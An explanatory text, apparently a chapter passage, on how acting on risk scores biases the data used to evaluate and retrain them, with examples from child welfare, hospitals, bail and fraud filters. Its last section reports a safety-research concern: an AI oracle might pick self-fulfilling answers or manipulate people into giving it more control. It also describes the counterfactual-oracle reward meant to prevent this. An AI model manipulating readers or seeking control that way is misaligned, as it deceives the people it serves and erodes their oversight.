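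If screeners investigate the calls that sound worst, a model trained on the remaining calls will underestimate the danger. In the example of ten identical calls, the four uninvestigated ones had a 50% risk. If the six investigated calls had been 1.5 times as dangerous, their risk without an investigation would have been 75%. The average for all ten would then have been 65%, but the doubly robust estimate would still have been 50%.

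*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) presents a way to include this uncertainty in a risk score. The analyst sets a limit on how much the two groups' risks could differ after accounting for the recorded features, then calculates the highest and lowest risks consistent with the data and that limit.

They tried it on 372,346 loan applications to an Australian bank, which had default data only for applicants it lent to. They trained an ordinary risk score on those applicants, and its AUC was 0.637 if there was no unmeasured confounding. If applicants without a loan could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar applicants with one, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. The data cannot show whether 1.5 is the right limit.

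Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of child welfare workers' discussions. When workers disagreed with a score, they often said that the algorithm lacked context or relied too heavily on a family's history. This is a reason to doubt that the records explain every decision, though it does not prove that the extra context made the workers' decisions more accurate.

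### The county's tool today

Allegheny County still uses the tool, according to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The page says the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". Allegheny County (2019) was more specific, saying that the tool predicts whether a child will later enter foster care.

Foster care is an intervention, so a model trained to predict it partly predicts how the county responds when it sees danger. A family can get a low score because support usually keeps similar families together, or a high one because social workers are quick to remove children from similar homes. A screener should not read the score as the risk the child would face if nobody investigated.

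The county's screeners sometimes decide against the score. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined calls from 2016 to 2018 in which screeners had a choice. Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 68% of Black children and 50% of white children. The decisions screeners made using the tool led to investigations of 50% and 43%.

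Stapleton and colleagues could not establish whether the screeners or the tool were more accurate. In their first analysis, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners. They also warn that accuracy is hard to measure when a prediction can affect the outcome it predicts.

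A county-commissioned evaluation by Stanford University researchers, summarised in Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), was more favourable. After the tool's introduction, screeners investigated more of the children with high scores and fewer of those with low scores. Further reports within six months became less common overall, but more common among cases that the law required the county to investigate, where the tool played no part. However, the later period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the county had changed other policies.

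The strongest evidence about such tools comes from a randomised trial in a Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how teams of social workers could see a similar score for a random selection of 4,681 reported families. Children in families with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Hospital records measure harm better than further calls or foster care because they do not depend on what child welfare workers decide to record.

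The Colorado tool also predicted removal from home, so a score can help people make better decisions even if it does not estimate the risk without an investigation. The workers did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score helped them focus on information it did not include, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances, and on whether another investigation would help. Their simulations suggest that following the score automatically would have produced worse results.

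In April 2026, the advocacy group NCCPR (2026), a critic of the tool, reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple. They allege that Allegheny County took their child because of their disabilities. The defendants are all people, but NCCPR expects the tool to become an issue if the case goes to trial.

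## Hospital warning scores that change the care they predict

Screeners in Allegheny County have seen a risk score since 2016, so the county's newer records partly reflect decisions that the score influenced. Hospitals and family doctors use similar scores and often replace them with versions trained on newer records. If a high score prompts extra care and the care works, the new records show patients with high scores doing well. A model trained on those records will give similar patients a lower score.

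Hospitals still have good reason to retrain their models, because patients and medical practice change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. From 2018 to 2023, its average AUC was 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.875 without it. Retraining can do harm when doctors act on a score, but this test replayed old records, so the predictions could not affect anyone's care.

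### Two rounds of retraining

Suppose 1,000 frail patients each have a 40% chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and 1,000 healthier patients each have a 10% chance. Family doctors give extra care to anyone with a risk score above 20%, and this care prevents three quarters of their admissions.

| Year | Score shown for frail patients | Extra care? | Emergency admissions among them | Score after retraining |
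|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | No | 400 | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | Yes | 100 | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | No | 400 | 40% |

The 10% score correctly describes what happened in year 2, but doctors take it as a reason to stop the care that kept the risk low. Year 3 has 300 more admissions than year 2. If everyone continues this way, the score will alternate between 40% and 10% indefinitely.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this practice *naive updating*. The original score, ρ₀, estimates the observed risk, E[Y|X]. Its replacement estimates E[Y|X, do(ρ₀)], where do(ρ₀) means that people who could act on the original score saw it. If hospitals then remove the original score, the replacement estimates risk under conditions that no longer exist.

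With repeated updating, each score depends on the one before:

ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ).

The function h gives the risk that remains after doctors have responded to a score. Higher scores prompt more care, so h slopes downwards, and only one score z₀ satisfies h(z₀) = z₀. That score correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors respond to it. If doctors respond weakly enough, successive scores settle at z₀. If raising the score by one point near z₀ lowers the remaining risk by a point or more, the scores end up alternating between two values.

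Suppose doctors respond in proportion to the score, with care that prevents 60% of admissions at a score of 40% and 30% at a score of 20%. The frail patients' scores in successive versions will be 40%, 16%, 30%, 22% and 27%, and will eventually settle at 25%. The score will then be accurate on new records, although the risk without extra care is still 40%. Liley and colleagues also show that a stable score does not generally minimize bad outcomes for the resources available.

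Their analysis assumes that each model learns only from the latest round of data, that each round has new but similar patients, and that doctors always respond in the same way. In practice, a doctor may remember why a patient was getting extra care and continue it after the score drops. Developers can also train on older records. In the example with a 20% threshold, training on years 1 and 2 gives a score of 25%, which keeps the care going in year 3. But adding year 3's records lowers the score to 20%, and the care stops. Liley and colleagues point out that developers who compare old and new records may struggle to tell whether the underlying risk has changed or doctors have been preventing harm.

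Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of such models in a 2023 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to a figure from the study, published by Newswise, at-risk patients avoid bad outcomes when hospitals use a model, so the records contain "mixed associations" between warning signs and harm. Later models trained on those records perform worse. Models that predict other outcomes could also be affected. If an alarm for kidney failure leads to care that also saves lives, a hospital's first model of the risk of death could underestimate the danger of kidney failure.

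### Updating Scotland's emergency-admission score

Public Health Scotland uses health records from across the country to calculate a score called SPARRA. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* explains that the score runs from 1 to 99 and estimates a person's chance of an emergency admission in the next year. Family doctors can use it to decide who needs closer follow-up.

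Version 4 updates a score that was already in use. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how researchers trained the new version on the records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018. Version 4 ranked patients better and estimated their risk more accurately than the earlier versions, and its performance was stable over three years.

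The researchers recognised that updating a score already in use can be unsafe, and they discuss how to do it safely. The accuracy results do not establish that an update is safe, because they compare predictions with recorded admissions. Doctors using an older score may already have prevented some admissions, which would therefore be missing from the records.

The size of this error depends on how often doctors act on the score and how much their actions help. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) warns that SPARRA could come to underestimate the risk of high-risk patients, but notes that emergency admissions have many causes and that the score plays only a small part in doctors' decisions. Suppose every patient in a group has a 50% risk, and the score prompts extra care for one in five of them, which lowers their risk to 45%. The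 group's observed risk would fall only to 49%.

A cautious way to introduce a new version would be to show doctors the higher of the old and new scores. In the two-group example, the frail patients would keep their 40%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* used a similar rule in a simulation of emergency triage. It let predictions make a case more urgent but never less, because fast treatment might have prevented a bad outcome and made an urgent case look mild. However, such a rule also keeps the old model's false alarms.

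### Why accuracy can fall when a score works

In the two-group example, the score has an AUC of 0.70 before doctors start using it. After extra care cuts the frail patients' risk to 10%, both groups have the same number of admissions, and the AUC falls to 0.50. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a score that was preventing 300 admissions a year.

A hospital might also reject a better replacement for its warning score. Liley and colleagues constructed an example in which the old model sorts patients into two levels of risk and the new one is a logistic regression. If nobody acts on the scores, the old model's predictions differ from the true risk by an average of 12.4 percentage points and the new model's by 5.6. But if doctors act on the old scores before the new model's training data are collected, the new model's error is 19.7 points. If the hospital compared this with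 the old model's original 12.4, it would think the new method was worse. Liley and colleagues advise training both kinds of model on the same recent data before comparing them.

A harmful score can stay accurate or even appear to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

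With invented numbers for 200 patients, the result could look like this:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.75 |

Thirty more patients die, and the model appears more accurate because the deaths are among patients it expected to die.

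Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a score self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after people begin to use it. They prove that this happens in a simple setting. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, it now treats only the patients with the better outlook, and the treatment makes no group worse off. The new policy can only harm patients if the hospital used to treat everyone, because it takes a useful treatment away from some of them, but it can only help if the hospital used to treat no one. The AUC does not fall in either case, so it cannot show whether the policy helped or harmed patients.

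Checking a score's calibration does not solve the problem. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 40% of patients with a score of 40% come to harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a score that is calibrated both before and after hospitals start using it is useless for deciding on treatment. If acting on the score had changed patients' outcomes, its predictions would no longer match them.

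They recommend judging a score by its effects on treatment decisions and patients' health, as the randomised trial of child-welfare scores in Colorado did. Where a trial is impractical, researchers can compare patients just above the score's treatment threshold with patients just below it. The two groups have almost the same predicted risk but get different care.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to scores and thresholds that change over time. In a simulated heart-disease programme that adjusted its threshold to refer 30% of patients, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. The method requires the programme to follow the threshold strictly, and the estimate applies only to patients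 near the threshold.

### Sepsis alarms that react to doctors

Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Hundreds of American hospitals therefore use an automated alarm from Epic Systems, a medical records software company. The alarm's model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

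Whereas the pneumonia model used the results of good care as a sign of safety, a sepsis model can make the opposite error by using care as a sign of illness. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score could rise, and the alarm would seem to have detected what the doctor already suspected.

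Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors have already ordered antibiotics for 80 of them. An alarm that went off for every patient with an antibiotic order would detect 80% of the cases without giving doctors new information. It would miss the other 20 patients, whom a warning might have helped.

The definition of sepsis can hide missed cases. Researchers often use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. To apply it to medical records, they usually count an infection as suspected only if a doctor ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so a patient whose infection nobody noticed does not count as a missed case.

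*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's first version in two Texas emergency departments. Of 5,433 visits by patients with sepsis, 2,253 had an alert, and in half of those the alert came after the sepsis had begun. Doctors could see the alerts, so some may have prompted the orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

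A fairer test uses only the scores from before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues did this for the second version of Epic's model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They studied 227,091 hospital visits and calculated the AUC in two ways. One used all scores up to the onset of sepsis. The other stopped earlier if a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

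| Health system | AUC using scores before sepsis | AUC using scores before the doctor's first order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The drop was only 0.01 to 0.03, so most of the second version's accuracy did not depend on these three orders. But the model uses many other records of what staff do, including nursing assessments and procedures, and a worried nurse may check a patient more often before anyone orders a test. The second version did better than the first, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same hospitals. Still, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

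Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, so its scores could not influence treatment. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they removed scores recorded after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. This offers limited reassurance because the study dated the start of sepsis from the culture or antibiotics, so patients with sepsis may have had few such scores to remove.

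When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUC fell to 0.75. This drop does not show how much the model depended on the actions of doctors who were already worried, because the remaining patients also seem to have been sicker. In a sicker group, it is harder to tell patients with sepsis from the rest. A second measure, which rises when more of the flagged patients really have sepsis, increased from 0.24 to 0.38, which fits this explanation. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was also 0.75, even with no scores removed.

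### Hold-out groups

To stop a score from distorting its own training data, Liley and colleagues suggest withholding it for a random group of patients and training the next version on that group's data. In the two-group example, a hold-out group of 100 frail patients would have about 40 emergency admissions, so the new score for frail patients would stay near 40%. The estimate would be less precise because the group is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 50%. A bank could do something similar by letting through a random few of the payments it would normally block.

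A hold-out group, whose doctors don't see the warning score, shows the risk under ordinary care. This can be much lower than the risk without intervention, because doctors still treat patients they recognize as being in danger. A pneumonia model trained on such a group could still associate asthma with lower risk if doctors treated asthma patients more intensively even without seeing a score.

Withholding a useful score also harms patients. The 100 frail patients would have had only 10 admissions with extra care, so withholding their scores leads to 30 additional admissions. As extra care prevents more harm, a hospital has a greater need for a hold-out group but a harder time justifying one. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* contrasts SPARRA with the sepsis alarm. Doctors may respond to a sepsis alarm within 15 minutes and save a life,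 so withholding it could be dangerous, whereas any harm from withholding a SPARRA score is likely to be small and slow to appear.

A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids some of this difficulty. Before a hospital introduces a score, nobody's care depends on it, so every patient is effectively in the hold-out group. The hospital can keep the records from this period to train later versions, but they will become outdated as patients and treatments change.

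Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the old score and using the new one alongside it. In the two-group example, doctors would first act on the 40% score and then treat the new 10% as the risk that remains. This keeps each score in the setting it was trained for. However, doctors would have to keep responding to every earlier version, and the cost of the extra care could grow without limit.

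### Heart risk with and without statins

When doctors can't withhold care to measure untreated risk, developers can instead state which treatment a prediction assumes. A heart-risk model such as Britain's QRISK3 can underestimate the risk without statins if some people in its training data started taking them during follow-up.

American heart scores may have gone through a slow version of the retraining loop. For years, doctors used a calculator called the Pooled Cohort Equations to decide who should take statins. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* reports that these equations overestimate today's risk by 40% to 80%. In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT, based on data from more than 3 million recent patients. It gives lower risk estimates, which may partly reflect the success of statins.

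*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) followed 193,885 Californians who were not taking statins at the start. Among people with a predicted ten-year risk between 7.5% and 10%, PREVENT's average prediction was 8.6%, and 8.1% had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal coronary event. The event rate was 13.5% among those who never took statins and 6.1% among those who did.

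The 13.5% is probably too high an estimate of the risk without statins, because people who had an early heart attack had little time to start taking them (immortal time bias).

A rough calculation gives a much smaller correction than the comparison between the groups, which suggests more than five percentage points. About 73% of this group started statins. If the drugs cut the risk by a quarter, and everyone who started had taken them from the first day, the group's risk without statins would have been about 9.9%, compared with the observed 8.1%. Most people took them for only part of the ten years, so the risk without statins would be lower than 9.9%, and the correction is probably less than two percentage points.

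Even a correction of this size could affect who gets treatment. The 2026 American guideline uses PREVENT, and *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applied it to an existing group of patients. The paper counted patients as advised to take statins if their ten-year risk was at least 5%, whereas the older framework used a threshold of 7.5%. The lower threshold offsets much of the fall in predicted risk, so the share of people advised to take statins fell only from 55.2% to 50.4%.

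Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, built models that predict heart risk under different treatments, using the records of 4 million British patients. They took the effects of drugs from earlier research, mainly reviews of trials, instead of estimating them from the records. They illustrate the results with Jane, a hypothetical 65-year-old with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140:

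| Model | Ten-year risk without blood pressure drugs | Ten-year risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction model | 15.32% | 17.68% |
| Model with the drug effect taken from earlier research | 17.25% | 12.79% |

The ordinary model makes the drugs appear harmful, as New Zealand's PREDICT model did. The correction reverses this and raises Jane's estimated risk without the drugs by about two percentage points.

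Another error appears if Jane takes the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The corrected model gives her a risk of 11.05% on treatment because it counts the benefit of the drugs twice, once directly and once through her lower blood pressure. Sperrin and colleagues solve this by continuing to use her blood pressure from before treatment, which gives a risk on treatment of 13.01% at both visits.

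They also built a model that can compare several treatments and accounts for patients who started or stopped drugs during the study. It estimates Jane's risk at 16.88% if nothing changes and 12.64% if she takes statins. If drugs, diet and exercise brought her blood pressure, cholesterol and weight to healthy levels, the estimate would be 6.22%.

These predictions are difficult to check. In their main tests, Sperrin and colleagues assumed that the imported drug effects were correct. They also tried a test that did not depend on this assumption, weighting patients who had kept to one course of treatment, much as Hernán and colleagues did in the zidovudine study. In this test, the model's predictions were consistently too high or consistently too low. But a few patients had extremely large weights, and the same approach gave estimates of the treatment effects that were in the wrong direction.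 The researchers therefore could not tell from the records whether the model or the test was at fault.

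## Bail decisions and blocked payments

A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, and a company cannot learn whether a payment it blocked would have turned out to be fraudulent. The records therefore contain no outcomes for the cases that looked most dangerous. By contrast, a patient who takes statins can still have a heart attack, and the records will show it.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in their 2017 paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*. The record contains Y0, the outcome without intervention, only when a judge releases the defendant.

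### Why released defendants are a poor guide

Training a model on the defendants whom judges released works only if there is no unmeasured confounding. Judges see defendants in person, so they may act on signs of risk that the data doesn't record.

Suppose 1,000 defendants look identical in a court's data. Half of them have relatives in the courtroom who promise to bring them to the next hearing, but nobody records these promises.

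| | Relatives present | No relatives | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would miss court if released | 50 | 250 | 300 (30%) |
| Released | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Released and missed court | 45 | 25 | 70 (14%) |

A model trained on the released defendants will estimate a risk of 14%, less than half the true 30%. Testing it on other released defendants will seem to confirm the 14%. Inverse-probability weighting does not correct the estimate, because every released defendant gets the same weight of 2.

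*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that overlap fails when every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, because the data don't show whether such defendants would return to court if released. One response is to assume that they would all have missed court. The model then has labels to learn from, but it also learns any mistake that the judges share.

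Lenders try to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which uses the behaviour of accepted applicants to estimate how rejected ones would have repaid. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption this method requires in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem at a microlending company. The repayment records could be used to test a model where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient. Zhao and colleagues describe much the same limit for agent logs.

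### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release many more defendants than others, and courts often assign cases to judges almost at random. A jailed defendant might have gone free under a different judge, so the people released by lenient judges offer some evidence about those jailed by strict ones.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used this variation to study bail in New York City, with data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model that combines many small decision trees to predict whether a defendant would miss court if released, based on age, current charge and criminal record.

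In one simulation, jailing the defendants whom the model rated riskiest cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. In another, using the model's ratings cut jailing by up to 41.9% without raising crime. "Crime" in these figures means failing to appear in court, which is the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Kleinberg and colleagues also report that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

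In both simulations, some defendants whom judges had jailed go free. Nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved, so the researchers had to estimate their behavior from similar defendants whom judges had released. If judges had good reasons for jailing the first group that are missing from the data, the estimated gains are too large.

*Contraction*, the method that Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced, avoids this problem because it only ever makes a lenient judge stricter. Suppose a court randomly sends 1,000 defendants to each of two judges:

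| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge, then model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Released | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| Released and missed court | 135 | 90 | 60 |

The analyst uses a model trained on other cases to rank the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, then hypothetically jails the 200 with the highest predicted risk. Of those 200, 75 missed court, as did 60 of the other 700. The strict judge jailed as many people as the lenient judge's total plus these 200, but 90 of the defendants she released missed court. The model therefore chose the extra 200 better than the strict judge did.

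The comparison requires that defendants be assigned to judges at random and that the judges differ enough in leniency. Without random assignment, the strict judge may have had more dangerous defendants. Mathioudakis, in *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, calls it a major drawback that contraction can assess a model only at release rates that some judge has used. In this example, it can't assess a policy that releases 95% of defendants.

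The last column also reflects some of the lenient judge's work, not just the model's. She had already jailed 100 people, perhaps because of something she saw in court. If she was unusually good at spotting danger, a model used alone on all 1,000 defendants would do worse than the table suggests.

### What the judges' differences can establish

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and treat the choice of judge as an instrumental variable. With two judges and defendants who look the same in the data, their formula for the risk if everyone went free is the difference in missed court dates divided by the difference in releases:

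(135 − 90) / (900 − 700) = 22.5%.

If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release, 22.5% is the risk among the defendants whose freedom depended on which judge they got. It is the right figure for all 1,000 only if these defendants are, on average, as dangerous as the rest. Judges probably disagree most about borderline cases, so this assumption is hard to believe, and Chen and colleagues themselves call it overly strong.

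Among released defendants, 12.9% missed court under the strict judge and 15% under the lenient one. Assuming instead that this trend continues in a straight line gives an estimate of about 16% for a judge who releases everyone. The 22.5% estimate implies that 90 of the 100 people jailed by the lenient judge would have missed court, while the 16% estimate implies only 26. Without either assumption, the analyst can say only that the risk is between 13.5% and 23.5%.

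The judges' own performance is easier to compare. Let T be the number of defendants in each group of 1,000 who would miss court if released. The lenient judge jailed T − 135 of them, so 235 − T of her 100 jailings were unnecessary. For the strict judge, the number is 390 − T. Nobody knows T, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one judge's numbers from the other's. The strict judge prevented about 45 more missed court dates and jailed about 155 more people unnecessarily.

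*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) uses the same cancellation to compare judges' decisions with and without an AI's advice. In its randomised trial of a bail risk-assessment tool, the recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate. This does not contradict the New York result, because the tool was different and the judges could ignore it.

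Replacing the judges altogether is harder to evaluate. Suppose a model would release 80 of the defendants whom judges jailed. Depending on how many of the 80 would have missed court, from none to all, the model makes anywhere from 80 fewer to 80 more mistakes than the judges on these cases. D'Amour explains that data from both groups in a trial can narrow this range further than data from the more lenient group alone, but cannot eliminate it.

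Judges' additional information does not necessarily improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of bail judges who could override an algorithm did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10% did not do worse, so a researcher still can't assume that the unrecorded information is worthless. Judges may also have aims that a prediction of missed court dates leaves out, such as preventing violence.

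### Releasing a few blocked payments

An automated filter applies one rule to every payment, so there is no lenient filter to compare it with. A company can create a comparison by letting through a few payments that it would normally block.

Michael Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, published in 2018, describes how the payments company Stripe distorted its own fraud data by blocking payments. He begins with a model that blocks every payment with a fraud score above 50. A year later, the company trains a new version in the same way on newer data, and it performs much worse in testing. The old model has blocked the payments with the highest fraud scores, so the new data contains few examples of the most recognisable fraud. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat says this does not explain such a large drop.

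Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments that scored above 50. Manapat illustrates it with a million invented payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraud among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each payment | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated total fraud | 10,000 | 80,000 |

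Each released payment stands for 20 that the filter would have blocked. The filter therefore targets about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%, and about 80% of the payments it targets are fraudulent. Stripe can use the same weights to train the next model. Without the released payments, that model would learn from data in which 1.1% of payments are fraudulent, instead of the true 9%. (Real fraud is much rarer. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at about one payment in 1,000.)

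If each fraudulent payment costs $50, the 4,000 that the company lets through cost $200,000, a twentieth of the $4 million it would lose by blocking nothing above 50. In return, the company gets its estimates, and 1,000 honest customers complete purchases that the filter would have stopped. Releasing 0.5% instead of 5% would cut the fraud cost to $20,000, which may justify increasing the margin of error on the 80% figure from about 1 percentage point to 3.5.

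Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the blocking threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very few near the top score of 100. A risk team can then set a budget for the fraud it knowingly lets through, for example $10,000 a month, and release the payments whose outcomes are most informative.

Stripe can use the same records to test any number of new rules. In one example, it lets through two payments with scores above 50. One is fraudulent and had a 20% chance of release, so it gets a weight of 5. The other is legitimate and gets a weight of 4. The estimated share of fraud among payments above 50 is therefore 5/9, or 56%. If Stripe raised the threshold to 62, it would block only the fraudulent payment, and the estimate would be 100%. Two payments are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same with millions of records.

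Very small release probabilities produce extreme weights, as in the HIV study. Manapat shows that the company's rolling 90-day estimates jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window. The problem grows with the number of possible actions. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for debt-collection policies, spreads its randomised cases across four ways to contact a borrower and eleven discount ranges. If a lender randomised 10% of its cases this way, each of the 44 combinations would get about 0.23% of all cases.

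The calculation also holds only if payments are independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat advises releasing or blocking the whole session rather than deciding on each attempt separately.

Insurers face the reverse situation, because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. If they investigate only suspicious claims, they may never discover a type of fraud that looks innocent. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. If one claim has a predicted probability of 40% and nine others have 5% each, an insurer choosing one claim would pick the suspicious one 47% of the time and one of the others 53% of the time. This takes investigators' time but doesn't require the insurer to knowingly let a fraud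 through.

### Why known probabilities help, and when release costs too much

In the HIV study, researchers had to estimate each man's chance of treatment from his records, so anything missing from the records could distort the weights. Stripe sets the chance of release itself, and a computer makes the random draw using only the score. At any given score, the released payments are therefore typical of all the payments the filter would block, including in ways nobody recorded, so the analyst does not have to assume that there is no unmeasured confounding.

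Random release would also correct the estimate for the 1,000 defendants who looked identical in the data, even if the analyst did not know about the relatives. The judge jailed 500 of them, and 230 of those would have missed court if released. If the court had released a random 50 of the 500, about 23 would have missed court. Each would be given a weight of 10, because the court released one in ten, so they would count as 230. Adding the 70 defendants who missed court after the judge released them gives 300 out of 1,000, the correct 30%.

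The company has to let through every payment randomly selected for release. If a reviewer can still block the ones that look worst, the old confounding returns. Overlap still has to hold, and the company must wait for the outcomes. Manapat allows 60 days because cardholders take time to notice and dispute a charge. If fraudsters learn that one in 20 payments that would otherwise be blocked goes through, they may try more often. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this combination, in which people respond to a model whose decisions also leave some of their outcomes unobserved.

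Releasing fraudulent payments is tolerable because each loss is small and a company can refund the victim. The expected cost of random release is the number of cases released times the risk of harm in each case times the cost of each harm. Suppose each command that a reviewer blocks has a 1% chance of destroying a $10 million database. Releasing 500 of them would destroy about five databases and cost $50 million, and the company would still know only that the risk was probably between 0.3% and 2.3%.

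Such an experiment is unreasonable at any budget if one failure could ruin the company or kill someone. The people harmed may also never have agreed to the risk. Bail is less clear, because releasing a defendant at random also spares someone from jail, but a judge would struggle to justify the release to the victim of a violent crime. Courts already assign cases to lenient and strict judges partly at random, and researchers can learn from this without asking a court to release anyone.

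Analysts can sometimes observe the outcome of a rejected action without allowing it. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* does this for automated cryptocurrency trading by recording market prices after the system rejects a trade. This is possible because prices keep moving whether or not the trade takes place, but there is no comparable record for a blocked payment or a jailed defendant. Even in trading, the recorded prices may differ from those that would have followed the trade, since a large purchase can itself raise the price.

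### Training an AI on answers nobody reads

A prediction can act as an intervention when people read it. If an AI announces that a company will do well, investors may buy its shares and customers may trust it more, which helps the company do well. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worry that an AI rewarded for accuracy could exploit this by choosing answers that come true because people believe them. It might also use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future dangers usually want instead a warning that proves false because they acted on it.

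Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle here is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. It works like this:

1. The AI gives its answer, o, to a question about some future quantity, F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, an *erasure event*, E, occurs. Nobody reads the answer. An automated system waits to see the true value of F and rewards the AI according to how close its answer was.
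3. If no erasure occurs, the AI gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which gives the highest average score for predicting the expected value of F. Since the AI earns nothing when people read its answer, its best choice is E[F|E], the expected value of F when nobody reads it. If reading is the intervention, this is the equivalent of the risk without intervention. The analyst needs no weights because every question has the same chance of erasure and the AI learns only from the erased answers.

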